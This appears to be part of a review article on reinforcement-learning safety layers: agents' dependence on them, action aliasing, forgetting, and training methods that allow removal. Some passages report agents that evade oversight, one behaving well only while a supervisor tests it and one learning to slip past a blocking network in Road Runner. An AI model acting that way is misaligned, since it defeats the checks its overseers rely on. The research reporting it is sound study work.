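The researchers used deep Q-learning, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. They compared four ways to train:

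- without the layer
- with a strict layer, which blocks any corridor with a collision risk above 1%
- with the strict layer and a penalty of 100 points for each blocked corridor
- with a lenient layer, which blocks only risks above 50%, and the same penalty

Unlike in the docking study, the agent receives a penalty for every blocked corridor at a crossing, whether or not it would have chosen that corridor. In principle, this lets the agent learn which corridors are dangerous without entering them.

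Könighofer and colleagues trained a conservative and a reckless agent in each of these ways. The conservative agent earned 30 points per apple and 100 for winning by eating them all, but nothing for cutting off its opponent. The reckless agent earned only 10 points per apple but 100 for any win, which encouraged it to get close to the other snake and make it crash. Both lost 100 points for a defeat. Training lasted 270,000 steps, and every 10,000 steps the researchers tested the current policy in 1,000 games without the layer.

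During training, the agents with a layer collected more reward. Without it, the order reversed. The conservative agent that had trained alone had fewer collisions and earned more than those that had trained with a layer. Penalties for blocked corridors clearly reduced collisions when the layer was strict, but not when it was lenient. The difference between training with and without the layer was even greater for the reckless agent, which produced these results over 1,000 games at the end of training:

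| Training of the reckless agent | Wins without the layer | Average reward without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 870 | 78.1 |
| Strict layer | 698 | 39.1 |
| Strict layer with penalties | 776 | 60.3 |
| Lenient layer with penalties | 741 | 45.1 |

With the strict layer on, all four versions won between 906 and 925 games, so they had all learned the game. When it was removed, the agent trained without a safety layer won about 40 fewer games, and the agent trained with the strict layer won about 210 fewer. The strict layer had prevented all defeats by collision, so most of the games these agents no longer won probably ended in a collision.

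Penalties for blocked corridors closed less than half of the gap between 698 and 870 wins. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the agent found these penalties hard to learn from because it received them for a choice that could lead to a collision some steps later, rather than for the collision itself. They conclude that the safety layer has to stay on after training.

Each test used 1,000 games, so chance in the games accounts for only about 3 percentage points either way. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because the published results give only one agent per training method. Groups of ten docking agents varied by around 25 percentage points through chance, and single agents could vary more. However, the conservative agent showed the same pattern on a different map, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

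### What happens when games remove a rule mask

Two other experiments removed a mask after training, but their masks mostly enforced game rules. An invalid action in a game usually wastes a turn and does no damage, so these experiments mainly test whether agents can still do the task without the mask.

In the strategy game that Huang and Ontañón used, agents steer a worker that gathers resources. With the mask, agents reached a return of 40 on every map. Without it, the same agents reached 33.5 on the smallest map, 25.9 on the next and about 17 on the two largest. On the largest map, they spent about 150 of at most 200 steps per game on squares that held no unit they could command.

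The mask-trained agents depended on the mask, but even without it they did much better than agents that had never had one. Huang and Ontañón gave the agents trained without a mask penalties of various sizes for invalid actions, and on the three larger maps none averaged a return above 1. Dependence is therefore not always a reason to train without a layer, particularly when the agent would otherwise fail to learn the task at all.

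In *Craftax*, a survival and crafting game with 43 actions, the outcome was the opposite. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* compares three types of neural network, each trained with four random seeds. Agents trained with the mask had average returns of 30.4 to 45.6 when they kept it, depending on the network, but −0.9 for all three types when it was removed. Agents trained without the mask reached 26.9 to 43.9, so the mask had raised performance only slightly. In a simple corridor from the dungeon game *MiniHack*, removing the mask cut the returns of mask-trained agents from a near-perfect 0.9 to 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3.

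The strategy-game agents may have kept more of their ability because their mask was incomplete. It covered which unit would act and which unit to attack, but not details such as the direction of a move. The agents could still make invalid choices about those details in training, and had to learn to avoid them.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent robotics research treats dependence on the safety layer as a known problem. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, report that SAC agents trained with a projection layer collided in 98.3% of episodes when it was removed, and they propose a training method to prevent this. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, also train robots with a layer they intend to remove, and they reward the robots for proposing safe actions.

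Other researchers keep the layer after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains and deploys each robot policy with the same layer, so that the policy can learn to avoid triggering unnecessary interventions. In such a system, a policy's dependence on the layer does no harm as long as the layer keeps working.

No published study appears to have run the on/off test on language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning while a layer blocked their tool calls. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a related experiment in which language models were trained with a safety guardrail in their input and then tested without it. The model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, earned the highest training reward of the three models but showed no improvement in the test. This guardrail did not block actions, so the result may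 not apply to training with blocked tool calls.

For agents that use tools, *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring attempted violations separately from actual harm. In its simulated financial transactions, external guardrails could prevent visible harm while the models kept attempting forbidden actions.

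## Why agents do not learn from dangers they never experience

Krasowski and colleagues blamed their safe agents' highway crashes on a lack of experience with danger. An agent can lack this experience in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. It may never see what a blocked action would have done. It may get the same result whether it proposes a dangerous action or a harmless one. It may never reach the states just short of failure, or it may forget the failures it did have.

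### Blocked actions keep their starting value

Suppose a Q-learning agent stands at the edge of a pit. It loses 100 points if it jumps in and 3 points if it takes a safe detour. All values start at 0, later rewards count in full, and each update moves a value halfway to the latest result.

Without a safety layer, the first jump lowers the value of jumping from 0 to −50. The value of the detour never falls below −3, so the agent prefers the detour after a single jump. With a layer that masks the jump, the agent can only take the detour, whose value falls to −1.5, then to −2.25, and eventually almost to −3. The value of jumping stays at 0 because the agent never experiences the result of a jump. If an engineer then removes the mask, the agent jumps because 0 is higher than the detour's value of almost −3.

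The error can spread to earlier states. Suppose the agent starts one step away from the edge. It can walk to the edge for 1 point or take a road straight to the goal for 2 points. Walking to the edge and then taking the detour costs 4 points, so the road is better. But if the update takes the maximum over all actions at the edge, including the blocked jump, then

value of walking to the edge = −1 + max(−3, 0) = −1.

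The agent prefers this to the road's −2 and loses 4 points in every episode, even though the layer is on. If the mask also applies to the maximum, walking to the edge is worth −1 − 3 = −4 and the agent takes the road. Masking the maximum does not change the jump's value, and it can hide the problem, because an agent that takes the road in every test never reaches the edge, where it would still jump.

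A pessimistic starting value fixes the example. If all values start at −10, the jump's value stays at −10 while the detour's rises towards −3, so the agent keeps taking the detour after the mask is removed. This works only if the starting value is lower than the value of the best safe action. If all values started at −2, the agent would still choose the jump once the mask was removed.

Pessimism also discourages the agent from trying safe actions. Suppose a bridge over the pit carries a penalty of only 1 point. With values that start at 0, one detour lowers the detour's value to −1.5, so the agent tries the bridge next. With values that start at −10, one detour raises the detour's value to −6.5, so the agent will try the bridge only by random exploration. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) describes a similar loop for agents that learn to estimate danger from feedback. Where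 the estimate is too low, the agent goes there and receives feedback that corrects it, but where it is too high, the error remains because the agent stays away.

With a neural network, a blocked action's value may not even stay where it started. A table stores each value separately, but a network computes them all from shared weights, so learning about other actions can change the blocked action's value. A policy's action probabilities can drift in the same way. In *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020), training with a hard mask collapsed after about 1.5 million steps. The underlying policy had assigned 100% probability to an invalid move and 0% to the others, so no move with nonzero probability remained after masking. The resulting agent played worse than random. A softer version of the mask kept training stable.

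The layer already has the information the agent lacks, and engineers can pass it on by adding a penalty for each blocked action. Könighofer and colleagues did this in Snake, with partial success. Engineers could also give the agent a model of its environment, so that it could predict the fall without jumping. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) suggest that an agent could learn such a model by exploring safe places. They compare this to chemists, who know to avoid some substances that no human has ever been exposed to.

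### Action aliasing: different proposals with the same result

Masking at least makes clear which action led to which result. A layer that corrects proposals can obscure this. Suppose the agent chooses a motor force and the layer caps it at 1. Proposals of 2 and 5 both lead to an executed force of 1, and so to the same next state and reward. If the best force is 0.8, the agent loses a little reward by proposing 2, but it loses the same amount by proposing 1.9 or 5, so it has no reason to lower its proposal. Once the layer is off, the motor runs at whatever force the agent proposes.

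Random exploration helps only when the agent's proposals are already near the limit. An agent whose proposals average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, will propose a force below 1 about 2% of the time and can then discover that less force is better. If its proposals average 5 with the same spread, it will almost never propose a force below 1.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, which studies how it affects two ways of training with a projection layer. In one, the layer is part of the *environment*. The agent proposes an action, the layer changes it without the agent seeing the change, and the critic learns the value of the proposal. In the other, the layer is the last step of the *policy*. The critic learns the value of executed actions only, and the algorithm calculates how changing the proposal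 would change the executed action.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two versions have the same best achievable return. For some algorithms, the versions are also identical in practice. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy method with a stochastic policy, makes the same updates in both versions because its critic takes only the state as input. The versions differ for algorithms such as twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), an off-policy method whose policy gives exactly one action per state and whose critic evaluates that action.

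When the safety layer is part of the environment, a perfect critic would give the same value to all proposed actions that lead to the same executed action. Its slope across those proposals would be zero, leaving TD3 without the slope it uses to update the policy. Errors in a real critic can help, because a network rarely learns an exactly flat surface and any remaining slope may still point towards the safe actions.

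When the layer is part of the policy, the problem moves to the chain rule:

effect of the policy's weights on value = (effect of the executed action on value) × (effect of the proposal on the executed action) × (effect of the weights on the proposal)

With the cap at 1, the middle factor is 1 for proposals below the cap and 0 above it, so the whole product is zero for a proposal of 2 or 5. With several controls, the middle factor is a matrix, the *Jacobian*. In the earlier example of two motors with a temperature limit, full power added 0.3 to the temperature from the first motor and 0.1 from the second. When the limit binds, the Jacobian of the projection is

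| | Change in first proposal | Change in second proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on first executed action | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Effect on second executed action | −0.3 | 0.9 |

If the agent raises its first proposal by 0.3 and its second by 0.1, the effects cancel out and both motors run as before. The matrix is *rank-deficient*, so the agent loses one of the two directions in which it could improve. At a corner where two limits meet, it can lose both. A better critic does not help, because the zero comes from the projection.

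### Remedies for action aliasing

The simplest remedy is an intervention penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w · ‖a_proposed − a_executed‖²

With w = 1, the penalty under the cap is 1 point for proposing 2 and 16 for proposing 5, so the agent can tell them apart. This works when the layer is part of the environment. When the layer is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not repair the Jacobian, so researchers usually add the squared distance directly to the function that the policy minimises. This *distance loss* bypasses the projection, but it considers only the current step and has no effect once the proposal reaches the edge of the safe actions. Markgraf and colleagues propose a third remedy, a second critic that learns the total of all future penalties and evaluates the proposals. This *penalty critic* can also move proposals further inside the safe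 range.

The researchers tested these methods on four simulated tasks: stabilising a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, getting a robot past an obstacle to a goal, and controlling a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each configuration seven times and kept the safety layer on during testing. The table gives TD3's average returns, with the average number of interventions in brackets. For each remedy, it shows the results for whichever of four penalty weights had the best average return.

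| Task | Layer in environment | Same, with reward penalty | Layer in policy | Same, with distance loss | Same, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0) | −13.2 (0) | −10.5 (4) | −8.1 (1) | −7.5 (17) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −42.8 (46) | −66.3 (200) | −49.3 (193) | −44.3 (135) |
| Navigation | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −51.3 (82) | −26.1 (44) | −31.0 (43) |
| Building energy | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −26.5 (23) | −13.6 (16) | −12.6 (12) |

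Without a remedy, making the layer part of the policy gave much worse returns in three of the four tasks, partly because some training runs never converged. This fits the theory that a rank-deficient Jacobian is more harmful than an imperfect, nearly flat critic. With a remedy, this version matched or beat the other, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Standard deviations between runs were often above 10 points, so the smaller differences in the table are unreliable.

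A remedy worked most clearly for A2C on the pendulum. Without a remedy, the agents averaged −177 points and 170 interventions. With the distance loss at its best weight, they averaged −7 points and 12 interventions. The safety layer was on in both cases, so neither group ever saw the result of an unsafe action. The improvement must have come from the extra information about the proposals, which shows that aliasing is a separate problem from missing consequences.

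Larger penalties can lower return or increase interventions. In the building, higher reward penalties brought TD3's interventions down to zero but reduced its average return from −16.1 to between −20.9 and −23.1. In the navigation task, where the safest good route passes close to obstacles, the highest penalty weight increased interventions from 84 to 97. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results there to the difficulty of balancing safety against the task. They did not test any agent with the safety layer off, so fewer interventions are only indirect evidence that an agent could do without it.

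### Recording the proposed or the executed action

When the layer replaces an action, the algorithm can store the result under the action the agent proposed or the one the layer executed. Suppose the layer replaces each jump at the pit with the detour. The table shows what Q-learning eventually learns if its value estimates start at 0.

| What the algorithm records | Value of jumping | Value of the detour | Choice without the layer |
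|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −3 | −3 | Either |
| Proposed action, with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −3 | Detour |
| Executed action | 0 | −3 | Jump |

Suppose the safety layer replaces a proposed jump with a detour. If the algorithm credits the result to the proposed action, the agent learns to value the jump exactly as much as the detour, which is called action aliasing. If it credits the result to the executed action, it updates only the detour's value, and the jump keeps its starting value. Either way, the agent doesn't learn that jumping would lose 100 points. A small penalty is enough to make the agent choose the detour, but only if the algorithm assigns the penalty to the proposed jump.

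Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study what agents learn when something changes their actions, such as a safety layer, a human supervisor or a damaged motor. They prove that if Q-learning records the executed actions and takes its maximum over all actions, it learns the best policy for an environment in which nothing changes the agent's actions. That policy would be ideal for an agent that will later lose its safety layer.

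The proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A layer that always blocks the jump breaks this condition. The proof also needs the maximum over all actions, which spread the wrong value to earlier states in the pit example. Langlois and Everitt note that the usual random exploration cannot guarantee enough variety in the executed actions, because the layer can change the random actions too. Their result therefore applies better to a supervisor who intervenes only some of the time than to a strict safety layer.

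The experiments compare Q-learning with virtual Sarsa, empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies. Sarsa resembles Q-learning, but it uses the policy's next action instead of assuming the best one. If a supervisor changes that action, virtual Sarsa still uses the policy's choice, while empirical Sarsa uses the action that was executed. Evolution strategies try many versions of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward.

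In one task, an agent chooses between working in a simulation or in reality. Honest work earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one more point in each. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first tests its policy in the simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor stops the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

Each method gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and were caught. Those trained with empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where they could exploit the flaw without interference. Evolution strategies produced an agent that worked without exploiting the flaw in the simulation, then exploited it in reality, which gave the highest reward. So an algorithm that takes interventions into account can learn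 to evade them. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because the supervisor can see what is wrong with the agent.

Taking interventions into account is sometimes useful. In another task, an agent can drink whisky on its way to a goal for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning with executed actions ignored this effect and drank the whisky. If it had recorded the intended moves instead, it would have treated the random moves as part of the environment and learned to avoid the whisky.

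An algorithm can also learn from both the proposed and the executed action. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a SAC agent that stores both. The critic learns from the executed action, which produced the result, while the actor receives a penalty based on how far its proposal violates the safety rule. For the cap at 1, such a penalty would be (a − 1)² for any proposal a above 1. Its slope is steeper at 5 than at 2, so it corrects the larger proposal more strongly, without the agent having to execute either.

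### States near failure are missing from the data

Even an agent that proposes sensible actions can make a mistake that puts it in an unfamiliar state. For example, the parking cart's safety layer never lets the cart travel faster than 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the wall. If the cart is moving at 3 metres per second at that distance, the trained network will still produce an action, but one that training never tested. The network extrapolates from slower approaches, in which coasting may have been fine.

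The gap in this cart's experience makes little difference, because outside the true safe set it will hit the wall whatever it does, although braking would soften the impact. The gap matters more when the layer is over-cautious or plans for the worst case. The highway layer had to allow for the car ahead braking as hard as possible. Most drivers rarely brake that hard, so an agent that gets too close can often fall back in time. Only the non-safe agents could practise falling back in training.

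An intervention penalty can teach the agent which actions to avoid in states where the layer is still in control, but it provides no examples from the dangerous states that the layer keeps the agent from reaching. This could be another reason why penalties closed only part of the gap in Snake, where agents with the strict layer had rarely played from positions with a high risk of collision.

Learned safety layers can have the same weakness. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) discusses a robot that handles a bag. The robot's safety critic learns from a policy trained only to stay safe, which may never pick up the bag. In deployment, the critic has to evaluate actions that serve the task, such as dragging the bag along the table, but its training included few or no examples of them.

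States missing from the training data are harmless if the agent never reaches them. Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum agents stayed upright without the safety layer because they had learned to keep well away from the limit. For agents that work closer to the limit, engineers can start some training episodes near failure or add synthetic near-collisions to the data.

### Forgetting rare failures

An agent that has learned from failure can forget what it learned. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues showed this with deep Q-learning in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). As the agent improves, it fails less often, so failures become a tiny part of its training data. Further training then changes the network's estimates for dangerous states without any new failures to correct them. Eventually the agent may return to those states and fail again. An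 agent that stores its estimates in a table does not have this problem, because an entry changes only when the agent revisits that state and action.

The simplest test was a game called *Adventure Seeker*. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 per step, plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so it is highest near the top, but a player who goes beyond 1 falls off. The best policy is to move right below a certain position and left above it. A deep Q-network quickly learned to avoid the fall, but with more training its policy collapsed to always moving right.

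Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network that predicts the chance F of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so the dangerous ones never disappear from its data. The Q-learning target then becomes

target = reward + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In *Adventure Seeker*, with λ = 40, all agents with this "intrinsic fear" stopped falling within 14 episodes. The researchers also prove a limit on its cost. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in dangerous states at most a fraction ε of the time, a perfect fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ = 40 and ε = 1 in 10,000, that is 0.004.

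Forgetting may not be the whole problem, since a deep Q-network that was shown its old catastrophes more often did no better than an ordinary one. The fear model also warns the agent several steps before a catastrophe, and this early warning may have mattered as much as the memory of past catastrophes. On the Atari game *Seaquest*, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of catastrophes about the same.

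Saunders and colleagues found similar behaviour in the video game *Pong*, where they defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen. A human watched for about four hours and blocked every move that would cause one, and a neural network trained on these decisions then took over. A comparison agent also started under human protection, but afterwards it was only penalised for catastrophes. It never stopped causing them, even though the penalty was larger than anything it could gain in a game.

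To find out why, the researchers counted how often the agent with the blocker still tried to cause a catastrophe after it had mastered the game. They varied whether it kept learning and whether it sampled its moves from its policy or always took the most likely one.

| Choice of moves | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random, according to the policy | 0.012 attempts per episode | 0.003 |
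| Always the most likely move | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not reduce catastrophic attempts while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did. During learning, the probability of a catastrophic move kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 30%. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent forgot the danger and had to rediscover it. Their test shows that continued learning causes the attempts. This is strong evidence for forgetting, but other kinds of instability in training could also explain it.

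An agent trained under a blocker with a large penalty never attempted the dangerous move when learning was switched off and it always took its most likely move. Like the pendulum agents, it did not depend on the layer to avoid this simple danger. An agent whose policy stays fixed in deployment cannot forget anything more, but engineers who stop training at an unlucky moment could deploy a policy that has just forgotten the danger. If the layer stays on with a penalty, an agent that has forgotten the danger can relearn it from an intervention instead of an accident.

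Later research has found forgetting in other parts of safe learning. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) describes a network that learns which areas are forbidden to an agent but can lose areas it had already identified. To prevent this, the method saves representative forbidden states from each round of training. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, agents became overly conservative when they kept only about the last two rounds of feedback, possibly because they had lost the evidence that some places were safe.

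*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a remedy much like the fear model's two sets of states. It stores safe and unsafe experience separately and keeps replaying the unsafe experience so that its safety predictor does not forget old kinds of failure as new failures become rare.

Retaining earlier learning can conflict with other goals, such as safety. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tested agents in environments that changed over time. Methods designed for safety had fewer violations than ordinary PPO but forgot more. Methods designed to preserve earlier learning forgot less but had more violations. A combined method that penalised changes to important network weights gave the best balance but earned somewhat less reward. These tests measured forgetting of earlier tasks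 in general, not only of their dangers.

### When experiencing danger is not enough

If missing experience were the only problem, agents trained without a safety layer would eventually become safe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compared PPO agents with and without a safety layer in two small grid worlds from their MiniGridSafe collection, training each configuration five times.

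In the first grid world, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for slipping into the lava. As in Snake, the layer masks moves whose risk exceeds a threshold, which is 1% in one version and 0.1% in a stricter one. Agents with either version earned high rewards early and rarely slipped into the lava. Agents without a layer learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

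These agents had plenty of experience with lava, so they may have failed to avoid it because of their rewards. Suppose the direct route has a 2% risk of lava and a safe route takes five steps longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route is worth 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 points and the safe route 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95, so even an agent that understands the danger perfectly will take the direct route. Raising the lava penalty to 10 points would reduce the direct route's value to 0.78, making the safe route better. PPO also chooses moves partly at random during training, which could have caused some of the falls.

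Saunders and colleagues describe how agents playing the Atari game *Road Runner* learned to die on purpose at a particular moment, because this let them repeat part of the first level, where they scored more points than on the second. An early version of the blocking network prevented the usual form of this trick. But after 16 million frames of experience, the agent had learned to get past this safety layer by waiting in the top right corner of the screen, where the network failed to recognise the danger.

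Pranger and Könighofer's other grid world contains an adversary that patrols a fixed route. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 1 if caught and loses 0.01 for every step. With a safety layer that allowed no risk of capture, the agents soon learned to reach the goal. Without it, their rewards stayed low and the adversary kept catching them until the end of training. The reward is unlikely to be the reason here, since agents lost a point when caught. An agent can learn from a capture that something went wrong, but not which route would have worked, and it has few successes to learn from if it seldom gets past the adversary.

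The agents with a layer had a large advantage in this comparison because the layer had an exact model of the grid world, while the other agents had to discover everything for themselves. The published results also cover only training, when the layer was on. Pranger and Könighofer did not test whether the protected agents could avoid the lava or the adversary without it, and those agents may have needed the layer as much as the Snake agents did.

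## Training an agent so that its safety layer can be removed

Some engineers cannot or do not want to keep the safety layer after training. Intervention penalties made agents safer without the layer in Snake and in spacecraft docking, but often not safe enough. Researchers have therefore developed ways to train agents whose layer will be removed. The simplest method lets the agent fail occasionally, and the most elaborate teaches it how the layer would respond in dangerous states the agent has never visited.

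### Why engineers remove a working layer

A safety layer can be too slow. Gadipudi and colleagues study teams of robots that cross a shared space, with a projection layer that corrects all their actions together. The layer needs a constraint for every pair of robots, so a team of 20 needs 190 constraints. Correcting the team's actions takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between control steps, while each robot runs its trained policy in 0.6 milliseconds. The layer also needs every robot's state and proposed action, so the robots would have to send these to a central computer at every step.

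Other layers rely on information that exists only in simulation. *PAC-MAN* (2026) trains a humanoid robot to dodge balls and uses exact geometry from the simulator for the safety calculations. The deployed robot has only its own sensors, including a depth camera.

A layer may also be stricter than the task requires. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, by Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), describes a game in which the layer blocks moves with only a very small chance of ending in a collision. They suggest removing such a layer when breaking the rule would be unfortunate but not dangerous. A neural network is also easier to verify formally without a layer.

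A slow safety layer can sometimes be made faster instead of removed. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) describes a quicker way to compute projections with several constraints, fast enough to be practical even in training with thousands of parallel simulations.

### Withdrawing the layer gradually

Carr and colleagues tested gradually withdrawing the safety layer in six small grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one, the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. The layer tracks every state the agent could be in, given its observations so far, and masks any action after which safely reaching the goal might no longer be certain. This requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

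The main experiments used REINFORCE, an on-policy algorithm that updates the policy after complete episodes. Some agents trained with the layer for 1,000 episodes before it was removed all at once. For others, the layer was active with probability p, which fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table shows how often agents broke the safety rule, averaged over the six grid worlds.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
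|---|---|---|
| No layer | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Layer always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

The paper labels these numbers as violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one violation, so they must be totals over 5,000 episodes. After the layer was suddenly removed, agents broke the rule in about 47% of the remaining 4,000 training episodes, compared with 63% for agents that never had a layer, so the protected start had taught them little about safety.

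Gradual removal works because the layer occasionally allows an action it would normally block, and one bad result can change the agent's choice, as in the pit example. Agents that lose the layer suddenly also fail, but so often that they have few successful episodes to learn from, which may explain why they improved so slowly.

The disadvantage is that training is no longer safe. Twenty-seven violations are harmless in a simulator, but 27 crashes could be too many for a real robot. The number also understates the danger of removing the layer, because the layer was still active for part of training. The five violations after training are a better measure of what the agents learned.

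In the experiments that compared returns, the agents also kept the list of states they might be in. This list comes from the same model as the layer, so the agents still needed a model after the layer was removed.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) aims to train a student agent to act without its teacher, while preventing failures along the way. The teacher is a program that chooses among several kinds of intervention as the student progresses. Each kind has its own trigger states. If these surround all the dangerous states, the student cannot reach a dangerous state without triggering an intervention.

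### Ending the episode at each intervention

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, also keep the agent from failing in training, but they make every intervention look like a failure. Their method, SAILR, needs a backup controller and an estimate of danger. For each action, the estimate gives the probability of eventual failure if the agent takes that action and the backup controller then takes over. The layer intervenes if

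danger of the proposed action − danger of the backup's action > η,

where η is a small threshold. Suppose the backup controller has a 2% chance of failing from the current state, the proposed action would raise this to 5%, and η is 1%. The difference is 3 percentage points, so the layer intervenes. If failure is already certain whatever the backup controller does, no action can be worse, and the layer lets the agent try anything. A rule based on the danger alone would block every action in that state.

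When the layer intervenes, the backup controller takes over in the real environment, but in the training data the episode ends with the agent's proposed action and a reward of −1. All other rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a real failure earns 0 from then on, so an intervention is worse for the agent than a crash. Ending the episode this way also removes action aliasing between safe and unsafe proposals, because an unsafe proposal no longer receives credit for what the backup controller achieves.

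Wagener and colleagues prove a limit on how often the agent fails once the layer is gone. If the danger estimate is never too low, then

failure probability without the layer ≤ estimated failure probability of the backup controller + η/(1 − γ) + ε.

Here ε is how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible return in the modified task. Near-term failures count more than distant ones. The agent can therefore be almost as safe as the backup controller while performing much better at the task.

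In practice, the limit is hard to use. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. An agent that falls short of the best return by one point, or 1% of the maximum, has ε = 1, which pushes the limit above 100% and makes it uninformative. Even a threshold of η = 0.001 adds 10 percentage points. The proof also allows a larger penalty, which divides ε by the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 100 points, the same shortfall would add only 1 percentage point, but the limit on lost performance would nearly double, and the modified task might be harder to learn.

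The proof also requires that, in every state where the layer can intervene, at least one action does not trigger an intervention. Otherwise, the agent may reach a state where every action ends the episode. If the route there earns enough reward, the best policy in the modified task is to take it despite the penalty, and that policy leads the agent into danger once the layer is removed.

In one experiment, a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a certain height range. One version of the safety layer predicted the height after only the next action, while another planned several steps ahead. The one-step layer prevented every violation in training, but agents trained with it were consistently unsafe once it was removed. Agents trained with the planning layer were consistently safe without it. Wagener and colleagues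 think the one-step layer probably intervened too late, in states where no acceptable action was left.

### Rewarding proposals that need no correction

CBF-RL, the method that Yang and colleagues developed for walking robots, lets the episode continue after an intervention. A projection layer corrects each unsafe proposal, and the agent receives a penalty that depends on what it proposed. The layer uses a control barrier function h, which here measures the distance to the nearest obstacle and limits the robot's approach speed to αh. The extra reward is

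r = min(αh − approach speed, 0) + exp(−‖proposed − executed‖²/σ²) − 1.

The first term measures how far the proposal exceeds the speed limit. The rest depends on the size of the correction and lies between 0 and −1. Both are zero for a safe proposal.

Suppose the robot is 1 metre from an obstacle, with α = 1 and σ = 0.5, and proposes to move straight towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The layer reduces the speed to 1 metre per second, and the agent receives −0.5 − 0.63 = −1.13. If the robot proposes 3 metres per second, the agent receives −2 − 1 = −3. The penalty counteracts action aliasing because it differs between the two proposals even though the executed speed is the same.

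Yang and colleagues multiplied this reward by 100 in the navigation task they used for their main comparison. The first proposal would then incur a penalty of 113 points, while a step at full speed towards the goal earns at most 20. This is a much stronger signal than the tiny intervention penalty in the spacecraft study.

The agent in this task moves through a flat area with randomly placed obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained agents with the safety layer, the extra reward, both, or neither, and tested them in 1,000 random environments.

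| Training | Success with the layer on | Success with the layer off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Layer only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Extra reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

An agent trained with the safety layer but without the extra reward did worse, once the layer was removed, than an agent that had never had one. Both agents had the same rewards, including a penalty for collisions, so this is a fairer test of dependence than the spacecraft comparison. Adding the extra reward removed most of the dependence, but an agent trained with both the layer and the extra reward still failed in 7.3% of environments without the layer, compared with 1% with it.

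The extra reward alone did almost as well as the combination, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points could be due to chance. The layer helped mainly by preventing collisions during training. It may also have made the agent more robust. When random disturbances affected the motion, agents trained with both the layer and the reward succeeded 91.7% of the time without the layer, compared with 87.6% for agents trained with the reward alone. The results do not show how much these figures would change if the researchers repeated the training.

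Yang and colleagues also tested CBF-RL on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot without a safety layer. The robot walked around obstacles even when its speed commands directed it straight at them. It also climbed stairs without terrain sensors, relying on the positions and movements of its own joints. In training, the safety calculation had used the position of the next step to keep the robot's toes from hitting it. On 30-centimetre steps, a robot trained without these safety measures caught its feet and stumbled, while the CBF-RL robot climbed up and down. These tests show that the method can work on hardware, but Yang and colleagues do not report a failure rate.

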